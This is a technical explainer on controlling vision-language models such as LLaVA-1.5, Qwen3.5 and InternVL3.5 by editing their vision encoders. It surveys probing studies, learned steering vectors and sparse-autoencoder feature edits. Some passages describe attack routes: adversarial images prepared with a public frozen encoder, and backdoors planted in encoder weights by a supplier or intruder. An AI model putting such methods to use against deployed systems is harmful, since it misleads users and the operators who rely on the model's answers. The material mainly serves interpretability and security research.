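# Controlling a Vision-Language Model Through Its Vision Encoder Alone

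## How an image becomes input to a language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and answers in text. Most consist of three networks in a row. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a much smaller network (the projector) converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model uses them and the user's text to produce the answer. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the blueprint that most multimodal models follow. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately and join them afterwards.

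All the information the language model receives about the image comes from the encoder's output, so a person who changes that output can change the answer without altering the language model or the question. Some people want to do this to steer a system they run, and others want to interfere with someone else's. How well either group can succeed depends on exactly what passes from one network to the next.

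### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but it is about as simple as the design gets, and researchers still experiment on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from CLIP (a vision encoder released by OpenAI), a two-layer projector, and Vicuna (an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters).

The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 numbers in total. It cuts the image into 576 square patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 by 14 pixels. A linear map turns the 588 colour values of each patch into a vector of length 1,024. The encoder then adds a code for the patch's position to each vector and passes the 576 vectors through a stack of 24 layers.

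Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which computes a set of weights over all the patches for every patch and brings in a mix of their contents in those proportions. The vector for a patch of brown fur can then include the information that the rest of the picture shows a dog. The second part processes each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Editing depends on this because a vector added to the stream halfway through the encoder stays in the sum through the later layers, along with whatever those layers compute from it.

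CLIP also has a 577th vector, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and summarizes the whole image. It takes on this role because OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, using a second network to turn each caption into a vector. A batch of N pairs has N² possible combinations of image and caption. Contrastive training raises the similarity between the CLS token and the caption vector for the N true pairs and lowers it for the rest. SigLIP, Google's later variant, scores each combination separately as a match or a mismatch instead of ranking it against the others in the batch. Both models learn from captions, so they can lose details that captions leave out. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that contrastive features miss fine visual detail.

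LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary and passes on the 576 patch vectors. It takes them from the second-to-last layer, which *OnceSelect* (2026) describes as part of the standard set-up. A plausible reason is that CLIP's training objective uses only the summary, so the patch vectors from the last layer don't affect the objective.

An edit that works on the CLS token, the summary of the image, may not affect the answer if the language model receives only patch vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) analysed CLIP's features mostly on the CLS token, but trained a new feature-finding network on patch vectors for the experiments that steered LLaVA. Some encoders have no CLS token. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity work, uses a SigLIP encoder that outputs only 729 patch vectors of length 1,152.

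Next comes the projector. For each patch vector z it computes

h = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · z),

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices fixed in training (bias terms left out here) and GELU is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The result has length 4,096, the length that Vicuna-7B uses for the words of a text. In the 13-billion version the length is 5,120, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out. The projector treats every position separately, so a change to one encoder vector changes exactly one of the language model's input vectors. The 576 results, the visual tokens in their projected form, then sit in the same sequence as the words of the question, and Vicuna's 32 layers process both together.

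The projector turns image patches into vectors that take the places of words in the language model's input but don't resemble words, at least in the early layers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, froze both CLIP and a small language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear map between them. The resulting model scored 920 on the perception half of MME, a standard benchmark, against 832 for the original LLaVA, whose developers had also trained the language model on images. On GQA, a test of questions about scenes, it scored 39.6% against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, so training only the map does reduce performance on some tasks. Inside the language model, the visual vectors came to match its existing features only around layer 18 of 26. Evidently, a vector can influence the answer without corresponding to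 any word in the vocabulary.

### Designs that change what an edit can do

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which is trained in two stages. The first stage updates only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, and the second updates the projector and the language model. The vision encoder, CLIP, stays frozen in both. LLaVA-1.5 also keeps it frozen, so anyone who has downloaded CLIP has an exact copy of LLaVA-1.5's encoder.

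Google's Gemma 3 also keeps its encoder frozen while the language model trains. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as a SigLIP variant with 400 million parameters that reads images at 896 by 896 pixels and produces 4,096 vectors. Ferrando and colleagues could apply edits to this encoder when it was paired with Gemma 3 language models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which is convenient for both researchers and attackers.

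InternVL3, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts with a pretrained encoder of 300 million parameters and trains it jointly with the rest of the model, which changes the encoder's weights. Someone who has only the original encoder therefore has an approximation of the one in the finished model, and how close it is has to be measured case by case.

Projectors also differ between models. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) describes how those of Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 merge each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens into one. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches of 14 pixels a side, and 256 tokens remain after merging. An edit to one patch therefore mixes with three neighbours before it reaches the language model. A resampler such as the Q-Former, used in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, has a fixed set of learned query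 vectors that draw information from all the patches by attention. Only the outputs of those queries go on to the language model, so positions in the sequence no longer correspond to positions in the image. InstructBLIP's resampler also takes in the user's instruction, so the question affects which visual information gets through. This cannot happen in LLaVA, because its encoder and projector have no access to the question.

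Some models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of five model sizes. Four have frozen encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters, while the 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma-4-12B, has none. It cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, puts each through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, and feeds the results directly into the language model.

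Harwath and colleagues have good evidence that when a model has no separate encoder, encoding moves into the early layers of the language model. They ran the same images through Gemma-4-12B with different captions and compared the image vectors at each of its 48 layers. The captions made almost no difference up to layer 12, but after that the vectors diverged quickly. They also processed text, image and sound separately up to a chosen layer and merged them there. On questions that require both the picture and the sound, accuracy stayed near the normal 40.4% for merges up to layer 12 and fell towards the 25% expected from guessing for later merges. The first dozen layers therefore behave much like an encoder, though not a very good one by the usual tests. With frozen layer-10 vectors, the model averaged 58.4 on a set of image classification and clustering tasks, compared with 73.6 for a small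 SigLIP 2 encoder. For anyone who wants to intervene, the larger difference is that these layers also process text, so a researcher has to choose which layers count as "the encoder alone" and defend that choice.

### What is common in late 2026

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study published in September, reports that most modern models still build on a pretrained encoder and treats joint training with the language model as common practice. In November, Brown and colleagues at Meta and New York University described the same pattern, but with more variation. Meta's Muse Glimmer keeps its encoder frozen, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million parameters.

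Two studies disagree about whether encoder-free models will replace those with encoders. Chen and colleagues found that encoder-free models were behind throughout the measured range but improving faster, and extrapolated that they would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations of training. Flagship models use around a thousand times that. Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, beyond the predicted crossover, and the encoder-free ones were still worse at answering questions about images. In their scaling runs, encoder-free models needed roughly three times the compute to match models with encoders, at every size. The studies may disagree partly because Chen and colleagues kept the encoder at one size as the language model grew, while Brown and colleagues enlarged both in those scaling runs. Enlarging both seems closer to what a developer with a large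 budget would do, which is some reason to expect encoders to stay. But Brown and colleagues also found that vision-only components work about as well inside the language model's first eight layers as in front of it, so the boundary between the two networks could blur even if dedicated vision components survive.

### Three ways to intervene, and the access each needs

If E is the encoder, P the projector, L the language model, x the image and q the question, then the answer is L(P(E(x)), q). There are three places to intervene before the projector.

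The most direct method is to edit the encoder's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. In the simplest case, E(x) becomes E(x) + d for a chosen vector d. Ferrando and colleagues made this kind of edit in the middle of the encoder. They gave it a blank white image, added a direction that stood for a visual concept, and asked the language model what the image showed. Applying such an edit requires control of the running software, so a model's operator can do it but a customer of a hosted service cannot. The access needed to find an edit varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* got its directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features, and training those required only CLIP and a stock of images. Gavrikov and colleagues instead learned 32 extra vectors to append to the patches inside a frozen encoder.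 They scored each attempt by the final answer, which required the weights of the whole model. Their vectors also pass through the projector and act directly on the language model, like a soft prompt (optimised vectors that stand in for words), so not all of their effect comes from changing how the encoder represents the image.

Altering the image replaces E(x) with E(x + d), where d is now a change to the pixels. A person only has to upload the altered picture or leave it where the system will fetch it. Preparing the picture is harder. Researchers who make adversarial images, which have small pixel changes that cause a model to misread them, usually work from the weights of the target's encoder or of a similar open model, so a public, frozen encoder matters most at this step. Pixels also give weaker control than activations. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 338,688 numbers and outputs 576 × 1,024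 = 589,824, so images can produce only a tiny fraction of the conceivable outputs.

The remaining option is to change the encoder's weights, replacing E with a different network E′. This requires write access to the model file before or during deployment, which a developer, a fine-tuner, a component supplier or an intruder might have. The changed encoder then processes every image from every user. The change can include a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that occurs only when a chosen trigger is present. A developer who downloads an encoder and never retrains it will ship any changes already in the file.

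### What counts as control

An edit to the encoder can certainly change the answer, since enough noise there will change any answer. A useful claim has to specify which outputs change, by how much, on what share of attempts, and what happens to everything else.

Gavrikov and colleagues built images whose red, green and blue channels each showed a different object, and asked models to pick the object they saw from a list. Among answers that named one of the three objects, InternVL3.5-8B chose the red one 30.0% of the time without intervention and 93.0% of the time with learned vectors in the encoder. The 93.0% is misleading on its own because it leaves out answers that named an object not in the picture, which made up 12 to 28% of all answers under the colour-steering vectors. When the researchers penalised such answers more heavily in training, their share fell to around 5%, but the rate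 for the red object also fell back to 29.4%.

An edit can also damage answers that the experiment doesn't measure. In a LLaVA-style model, the encoder's output doesn't depend on what the user types, so an edit meant to change the answer about a dog's breed is still present when the next question is about the number on the dog's collar.

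## Testing how much of the answer the encoder can decide

Finding a good edit takes work, but a few easier tests can show beforehand whether one could succeed. An edit to the encoder will fail if the concept it targets doesn't reach the language model in a usable form, or if the concept does reach it but the language model still answers from its priors. If neither problem appears, a researcher can train an edit directly on the final answer to estimate roughly what a simpler edit could achieve.

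### Is the information in the visual tokens?

The usual tool here is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. For an activation vector a, it computes one score per class,

s = W · a + b,

and picks the class with the highest score. A researcher records the activations for a set of labelled images, fits W and b on some of them while the network stays frozen, and measures accuracy on the rest. If the probe can tell red cars from blue ones well above chance, the activations contain the colour in a form that one matrix multiplication can extract.

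High accuracy doesn't show that the language model uses the information. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because it may be present in a nonlinear form, or the probe may have had too few training examples. Gavrikov and colleagues' probes for Qwen3.5-9B took all 784 patch vectors as input, about 900,000 numbers, but for most tests they had only 1,200 training images. More images might well have raised the accuracy.

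Even if the encoder's output contains the concept, the projector could remove it. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each image, they listed the most similar images according to the encoder's output and compared that list with one made from the projector's output. In LLaVA and Idefics2, the two lists shared about half their entries, with a maximum of 61.6% for LLaVA when the lists had 100 entries. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the entries differed.

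Changed neighbours don't imply lost information. Stretching a space along one axis can change which points are closest, yet the stretch can be undone exactly. Li and colleagues also tested retrieval on photographs of 200 bird species, counting how often the five nearest images included one of the right species. For Qwen2.5-VL the rate rose from 11.7% before the projector to 26.4% after it, so retrieval improved for the model whose neighbours changed most. The rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

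Their other test is more relevant to an editor. They trained a separate network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, its average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Because they had normalised the vectors, a network that ignored its input and always returned the average vector would presumably score about 1. If so, LLaVA's projector keeps nearly everything, which is unsurprising because it maps 1,024 numbers per patch to 4,096. Idefics2 has a resampler that reduces 576 vectors to 64, so some loss is likely. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL probably reflects a failure of the rebuilding network, since a model whose projector destroyed everything couldn't answer questions about images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish loss in the projector from failure of the rebuilding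 network.

The losses may matter more for small details. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and the patches showing that number were among the ten the network rebuilt worst. But across images, the correlation between rebuilding error and caption quality was between −0.08 and −0.10 for LLaVA, about −0.22 for Idefics2, and indistinguishable from zero for Qwen2.5-VL. These correlations are too weak to support the abstract's claim that such losses "reliably predict" failures. A projector like LLaVA's is therefore unlikely to block an edit, but someone working with a resampler should fit a probe both before and after it.

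### Does the language model use it?

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers they could get from an encoder's output alone with the answers the whole model gave. They connected each of four encoders to the language model Vicuna through a projector, trained only the projector, and chose six tasks that need little knowledge beyond the picture. In the matching task, for example, one image has a marked point, a second image of the same scene has four lettered points, and the model must give the letter of the matching point. To answer from the encoder alone, they compared the patch vector at the marked point with those at the four lettered points and chose the most similar. They also asked the full model the same questions with a blank image. The results for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, were as follows.

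| Task | CLIP's output alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same use | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which picture shares a style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Which image shows a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

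On most of these tasks the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. Fu and colleagues could still read the answer from the image vectors after the projector and through most of the language model, so those stages had not removed the information. Extending the text prompt with up to ten learned vectors, trained on 1,000 examples of the task, helped only slightly.

Next they trained the encoder, the projector and the language model in turn on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. They also measured the distance between the mix of letters a model chose and the mix of correct letters, where 0 means identical. In the point-matching task the distance was 0.494 for the untrained model, 0.500 after training the encoder and 0.121 after training the language model. This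 is evidence against control through the encoder, because even training the encoder on the correct answers didn't remove the language model's preference for certain letters.

This finding may not generalise far. The comparison favours the encoder, since the researchers supplied the positions of the points, while the full model first had to find the letters in the picture. In these models, Vicuna had also not been trained on images. Fu and colleagues did find similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the parts together, but all three are now old. The experiments by Gavrikov and colleagues below show that current models can use at least some of what the encoder supplies very well.

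An editor has a harder task when the language model already expects a particular answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and 727 that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. At each layer of the language model, they computed the scores (logits) that the words for the visible and usual properties would receive if processing stopped there. At the last layer, the visible colour scored higher than the usual one in 58% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. This share was mostly higher in larger versions of a model. It rose to 87% for InternVL2 at 26 billion parameters, and from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion for Qwen2-VL.

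When a model answers "yellow" to a blue banana, its activations usually still encode the blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the activations for the blue banana with those for a normal one. The difference was about as large in failures as in successes, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the models. Linear probes detected the colour equally well in both groups a tenth of the way into the language model. These measurements were taken inside the language model, not at the encoder's output, but image information can only get there through the encoder.

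They also report that the gap between the two final scores predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This adds little, because they define success as the visible property having the higher final score. The size of the gap is still unexplained.

In a more useful causal experiment, they ran each model on the normal banana, saved its activations at one layer of the language model, and substituted them at the same layer while the model processed the blue banana. With 100 colour examples for each of nine models, replacing the activations at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the activations at the image positions changed 51 to 84%, compared with 0 to 2% for the text positions and 0 to 1% for the last position alone. So the answer depends on information spread over the image positions,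 which are the ones an encoder edit can change.

No answer changed in the opposite direction because the substituted activations came from a yellow banana, so the new visual information and the language model's expectation both favoured "yellow". An edit that contradicts the expectation is likely to be harder. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models keep their answer to a classic visual illusion even when the picture is changed to make that answer wrong. It attributes this partly to memorised answers and partly to other causes, including low image resolution and poorly separated visual features. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also concludes that models from several families hold reliable visual evidence but underuse it.

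The language model can also compensate for weak visual features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by disabling parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP. An edit that only weakens a concept in a few patches may therefore do nothing, because the language model can recover the concept from the other patches.

Before trying to make a model report a blue banana, it makes sense to run an easy test: show it a real picture of one and ask the intended question. Replacing the encoder's whole output with its output for that picture gives the language model exactly the same input as showing the picture, so the answer will be the same. If the answer is still "yellow", an edit that imitates the picture will fail too, and only an edit that does something no ordinary picture does has a chance.

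### How far can an optimised edit go?

Gavrikov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. Their pictures with a different object in each colour channel were one of seven conflicts. In each, two or three visual properties carry different objects, and the model has to say which of 16 listed objects best describes the image. The conflicts were:

- left half against right half
- top half against bottom half
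- foreground against background, with one picture partly covering the other
- red, green and blue channels
- low against high spatial frequencies, meaning broad light and dark regions against fine edges
- amplitude against phase
- the depicted object against a different word written over it

Images in the amplitude and phase conflict combine the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, where amplitude is the strength of each wave and phase is its alignment. Most of what makes an object recognisable depends on the phase. In the neutral condition, models named the object from the phase photograph in at least 98.7% of answers that named either object, and people did so in 97.4%.

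To see where this information was available, they fitted linear probes at every layer of four models to predict which object each property carried. Accuracy peaked at 96 to 99% for left and right, top and bottom, and object and text. For the other conflicts, it peaked at 86% for foreground and background, 72% for the two frequency bands, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for the colour channels. Guessing would give about 6%, or 10% for colour, where the probe had ten classes. These figures average over the properties in a conflict, so the 62% could combine high accuracy for the phase object with low accuracy for the amplitude object.

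Before fitting the probes, the researchers tried to steer the models with words. For each property, GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI model) proposed up to twelve prompts in rounds, using the mistakes from earlier prompts to write new ones. Prompts worked well for position and for choosing between object and text, with at least 96% of answers matching the request. They worked much less well for foreground and background, and had almost no effect for red. Asking for the amplitude object mostly increased wrong answers: on average, the share of answers naming that object rose from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the share naming neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. Adding five solved examples to the prompt didn't help either. When the examples all favoured the top object, Gemma-4-E4B chose it 4.6% of the time, down from 48.9%.

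Gavrikov and colleagues link the failures of prompting to weak information in the visual tokens. That explanation fits amplitude and colour. It is less convincing for foreground and background, where at least part of the problem seems to be how the models use the information. The probe reached 86% on this task, while the best prompts for InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached only 55 to 68%. When asked to explain the solved examples, the models mostly described both objects but almost never named foreground or background as the rule. Larger Qwen3.5 models also followed these prompts better, with the foreground rate rising from 53.1% at 0.8 billion parameters to 74.5% at 27 billion.

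The optimised edit is their set of 32 learned vectors, which take part in attention at every layer of the encoder, so patches draw on them and they draw on the patches. For Qwen3.5-9B that makes 32 × 1,152 = 36,864 adjustable numbers. If t is the object carried by the wanted property and S is the set of objects in the image, training minimises

−log p(t) − λ · log Σ p(c), summed over c in S.

The first term raises the probability of the wanted object. The second penalises naming an object that isn't in the picture, with weight λ, normally 5. The researchers trained one set of vectors per property, for up to 10,000 steps with 32 images each. They trained and tested on different objects, so the vectors had to select by the property itself rather than favour particular answers.

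The table gives the share of answers that went to the targeted property, among answers naming an object in the picture.

| Target | InternVL3.5-8B: neutral / prompt / learned vectors | Qwen3.5-9B: neutral / prompt / learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 54.4 / 54.6 / 98.3% | 52.9 / 68.4 / 99.3% |
| Background | 45.6 / 58.7 / 96.9% | 47.1 / 63.2 / 97.3% |
| Low frequencies | 60.4 / 67.5 / 98.8% | 55.8 / 63.1 / 99.3% |
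| High frequencies | 39.6 / 47.9 / 98.7% | 44.2 / 58.2 / 87.4% |
| Written text | 43.3 / 98.7 / 98.4% | 12.0 / 98.5 / 97.7% |
| Red | 30.0 / 28.4 / 29.4% | 32.6 / 33.0 / 44.7% |
| Green | 55.3 / 56.5 / 67.1% | 47.1 / 48.8 / 86.2% |
| Blue | 14.7 / 14.7 / 17.0% | 20.3 / 29.0 / 29.7% |
| Amplitude | 0.3 / 2.0 / 0.8% | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.1% |

The gains for foreground, background and frequency are very large. The colour results for InternVL3.5-8B come from the runs with the heavier penalty on absent objects. Without that penalty, the red rate had looked much better than it was. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that colour is hard because the encoder's first step mixes the three colour channels of each patch, and later layers can't easily separate them. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why green is so much easier than red in Qwen3.5-9B.

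Probe accuracy only roughly predicts these results. The best probe accuracy for the frequency conflict was 72%, not far above the 62% for amplitude and phase, yet the learned vectors could select either frequency band and had no effect on amplitude. A poor probe result therefore suggests difficulty, but the optimisation is still worth trying.

The vectors' effect depends only slightly on how the question is worded. With nine other neutral wordings, the rate for the targeted property stayed within 5.6 percentage points of the original for Qwen3.5-9B and 6.7 for InternVL3.5-8B. However, all of these wordings were for the same task, choosing from a list of objects.

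### What the learned vectors leave unclear

The learned vectors change the encoder's representation of the image, but they also reach the language model as a soft prompt. The projector merges the 32 vectors into eight, and the language model receives four before the image and four after it. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes an experiment that separates the two effects, so these results don't establish how much changing the image representation alone can do.

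The learned vectors draw on the patches inside the encoder, so their final values depend on the image. They could, for example, encode the identity of the background object and make it easily available to the language model at eight positions. An ordinary soft prompt can't do this because it is the same for every image.

Two more runs would largely show how much the learned vectors act through the image patches and how much they act directly on the language model. One would discard the vectors after the encoder, so that only their influence on the patches remained. The other would block the patches from attending to the vectors but still pass the vectors to the language model. Retraining the vectors under each restriction would be fairer than testing the existing ones, which were trained with both routes open.

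It seems likely that the changes inside the encoder matter, but the evidence so far is indirect and their share of the effect is unknown. The learned prompt vectors of Fu and colleagues barely helped, which suggests that a soft prompt alone might not account for a rise from 55% to 98%. But they used up to ten vectors, on an older kind of model and on different tasks. In the frequency result, the rate of 98.7% for the high-frequency object is also hard to explain if the ordinary visual tokens identify the objects as poorly as the probe's accuracy suggests. However, the probe was trained on 1,200 images and may underestimate how well the tokens identify the objects.

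### What input vectors alone can do

Some of the limits of a soft prompt follow from how attention works. Take one attention head in one layer. Each position i has a query qᵢ, and each position j it draws on has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output tᵢ is an average of the values, with weights proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), leaving out a scaling constant. Now add one learned vector with key kₛ and value vₛ. The output becomes

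tᵢ′ = (1 − αᵢ) · tᵢ + αᵢ · vₛ,

where αᵢ is the share of attention that goes to the new vector. The old average is still there, scaled down, and the relative weights among the original positions are the same as before. If position i drew three times as heavily on the dog's patches as on the cat's, it still does. All the new vector can do at this step is mix in its own value.

This limit applies to a single layer. The changed outputs produce different queries, keys and values in the next layer, so the relative weights can shift from there on. A soft prompt can therefore have a large effect in a deep network. The same calculation applies to learned vectors inside an encoder, which has 24 layers in InternVL3.5-8B and 27 in Qwen3.5-9B.

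In practice, where the vectors enter affects how well they work. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that learned vectors at a language model's input did significantly worse than learned activations at every layer, and it ranks prompts made of words below both. Adding more vectors also helped, up to about 200 for summarising text but only 10 for describing tables.

The language model's training sets a different kind of limit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt is then evidence about which task is at hand, and evidence can't raise the probability of a task that started at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. For encoder edits, the theory is more a guide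 than a strict bound, because vectors that correspond to no real text or image needn't behave like evidence.

Controlling all the visual tokens gives much more influence than adding a soft prompt beside them, because it changes the keys and values at the image positions. This can shift the relative attention weights from the first layer, and each position can hold anything the projector can produce. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder controls 589,824 free numbers. This is still less control than setting the language model's input vectors directly, because each vector has 4,096 dimensions and the projector's outputs lie on a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions within that space.

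Most encoder editing moves a single feature by adding one fixed direction at a chosen strength. That leaves one free number, or 576 if the strength can differ from patch to patch. The learned vectors of Gavrikov and colleagues have about 33,000 to 37,000 free numbers, more than a single-feature edit but fewer than the larger edits. Success with the larger edits therefore doesn't show that moving one feature would work.

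A failure also applies only to the kind of edit tested. No fixed set of 32 vectors made the models name the amplitude object, but someone with free control of the visual tokens could do it by replacing them with the encoder's output for the photograph that supplied the amplitudes. This person already knows which object to insert. A fixed edit has to work for every picture, so it depends on the encoder to identify the object.

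## Finding a feature in the encoder and editing it

The simplest edit adds one direction to the encoder's vectors, and the hard part is finding a direction that represents the intended concept. Researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find it. They record activations at one layer of the encoder, train an SAE on them, work out what its units respond to, choose which patches to edit and how strongly, and then run the whole model with the edit applied. Pach, Karthik and colleagues did all of this with LLaVA-1.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, without changing the model's weights.

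### Training the autoencoder

A single number in an encoder vector is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. Pach and colleagues give the example of a number in CLIP's vectors that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. The common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than a vector has numbers, so it spreads each concept across many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. An SAE is meant to undo this by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

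Let v be the encoder's vector for one patch. The SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc · (v − b)),

v̂ = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

The list a holds the activations of the SAE's n units, and n is usually many times the length of v. Each unit k has a direction wₖ, which is one column of the SAE's decoder matrix, and b is a learned offset. In the simplest version σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

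‖v − v̂‖² + λ · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most units stay at zero for any given patch. Neither term requires labelled images.

A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more than K units and a plain one fewer. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its units in nested groups and adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first group, then the first two, and so on. The early units have to reconstruct the vector reasonably well by themselves, which pushes them towards broad concepts and leaves the detail to later units.

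For steering, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 units on CLIP, 64 for each of the 1,024 numbers in a patch vector. They set K to 20 and trained on two random patches from each image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Ferrando and colleagues used 8,192 units, with 25 active per patch, and trained in one pass over 1.28 million ImageNet images. Training took about six hours on one GPU for Gemma 3's encoder and three hours for InternVL3's, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

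Twenty active units may be too few for an image patch. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active units per patch in ReLU SAEs trained on a smaller CLIP model, with the highest counts near the centre of the picture. The usual count for words in the language model GPT-2 is 20 to 50, though the comparison is rough because these counts depend on λ. SAEs with a tighter limit on active units tend to have cleaner units but discard more of the vector. When Pach and colleagues raised the limit, K, from 1 to 50 in one series of SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the share of variance reconstructed rose from 31.3% to 74.9%, while their average score for the similarity of images that activate the same unit fell from 0.37 to 0.07.

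### Working out what a unit stands for

The usual way to identify what a unit represents is to look at the images that activate it most. Pach and colleagues labelled their pencil unit by hand in this way. But these images also show the concept's usual surroundings. Ferrando and colleagues had a model describe units from their top images and compared this with their own method, steering, which adds the unit's direction to a blank image. They examined the 300 units where one quality score differed most between the methods. When they marked the active regions with a heatmap, over 40% of these units were described as an animal from the top images but as a background from steering. For example, the top images led the model to describe a unit for branches as a bird on a branch.

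Steering a blank image isn't the better method overall, though. Ferrando and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating pictures from them and checking whether the unit responded more strongly to these than to random photographs. For Gemma 3's middle layer, it favored the generated picture 67.5% of the time with descriptions from steering, 79.1% with the better version of the top-image method, and 83.8% with the two combined. Larger language models gave better descriptions but can also invent things. Given a blank image and no edit, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 described a bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly reported a white space. It is therefore worth checking the model's unedited answer first.

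Labelling tens of thousands of units by hand is impractical. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) repeated the set-up of Pach and colleagues and named every unit with a tool called CLIP-Dissect. The tool runs a large set of images through a CLIP model and records how well each image matches each name on a list. It then gives each unit the name whose pattern of matches across the images is closest to the unit's pattern of activation.

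An editor normally starts with a concept and needs to find its unit, which is the reverse of what these methods all do. Joseph and colleagues handled this by comparing two sets of images, one with the concept and one without, and keeping every unit whose average activation was higher on the first set by more than a threshold. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) has a neater solution, which is to train CLIP to produce sparse features from the start. Its text encoder uses the same features, so a researcher can enter a concept's name and see which features activate. But this requires a specially trained encoder, so it doesn't help with existing models.

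Sometimes an SAE has no unit for a concept. In the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the units covered 96.3% of the 1,197 names on a list of common visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists derived from ImageNet, the collection they had trained it on. Even these figures may be too high, because CLIP-Dissect gives each unit the best available name even if the match is poor. Kulkarni and colleagues then removed the least useful units and trained new ones for the missing concepts.

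### Choosing the layer, the patches and the strength

An SAE works only at the layer it was trained on, so the layer has to be chosen first. Pach and colleagues chose layer 22, the second-to-last of 24 counting from zero. LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors from this layer, so the edited vectors go straight into the projector. An edit at an earlier layer also passes through the remaining encoder layers, which can spread it to other patches, build on it or partly cancel it.

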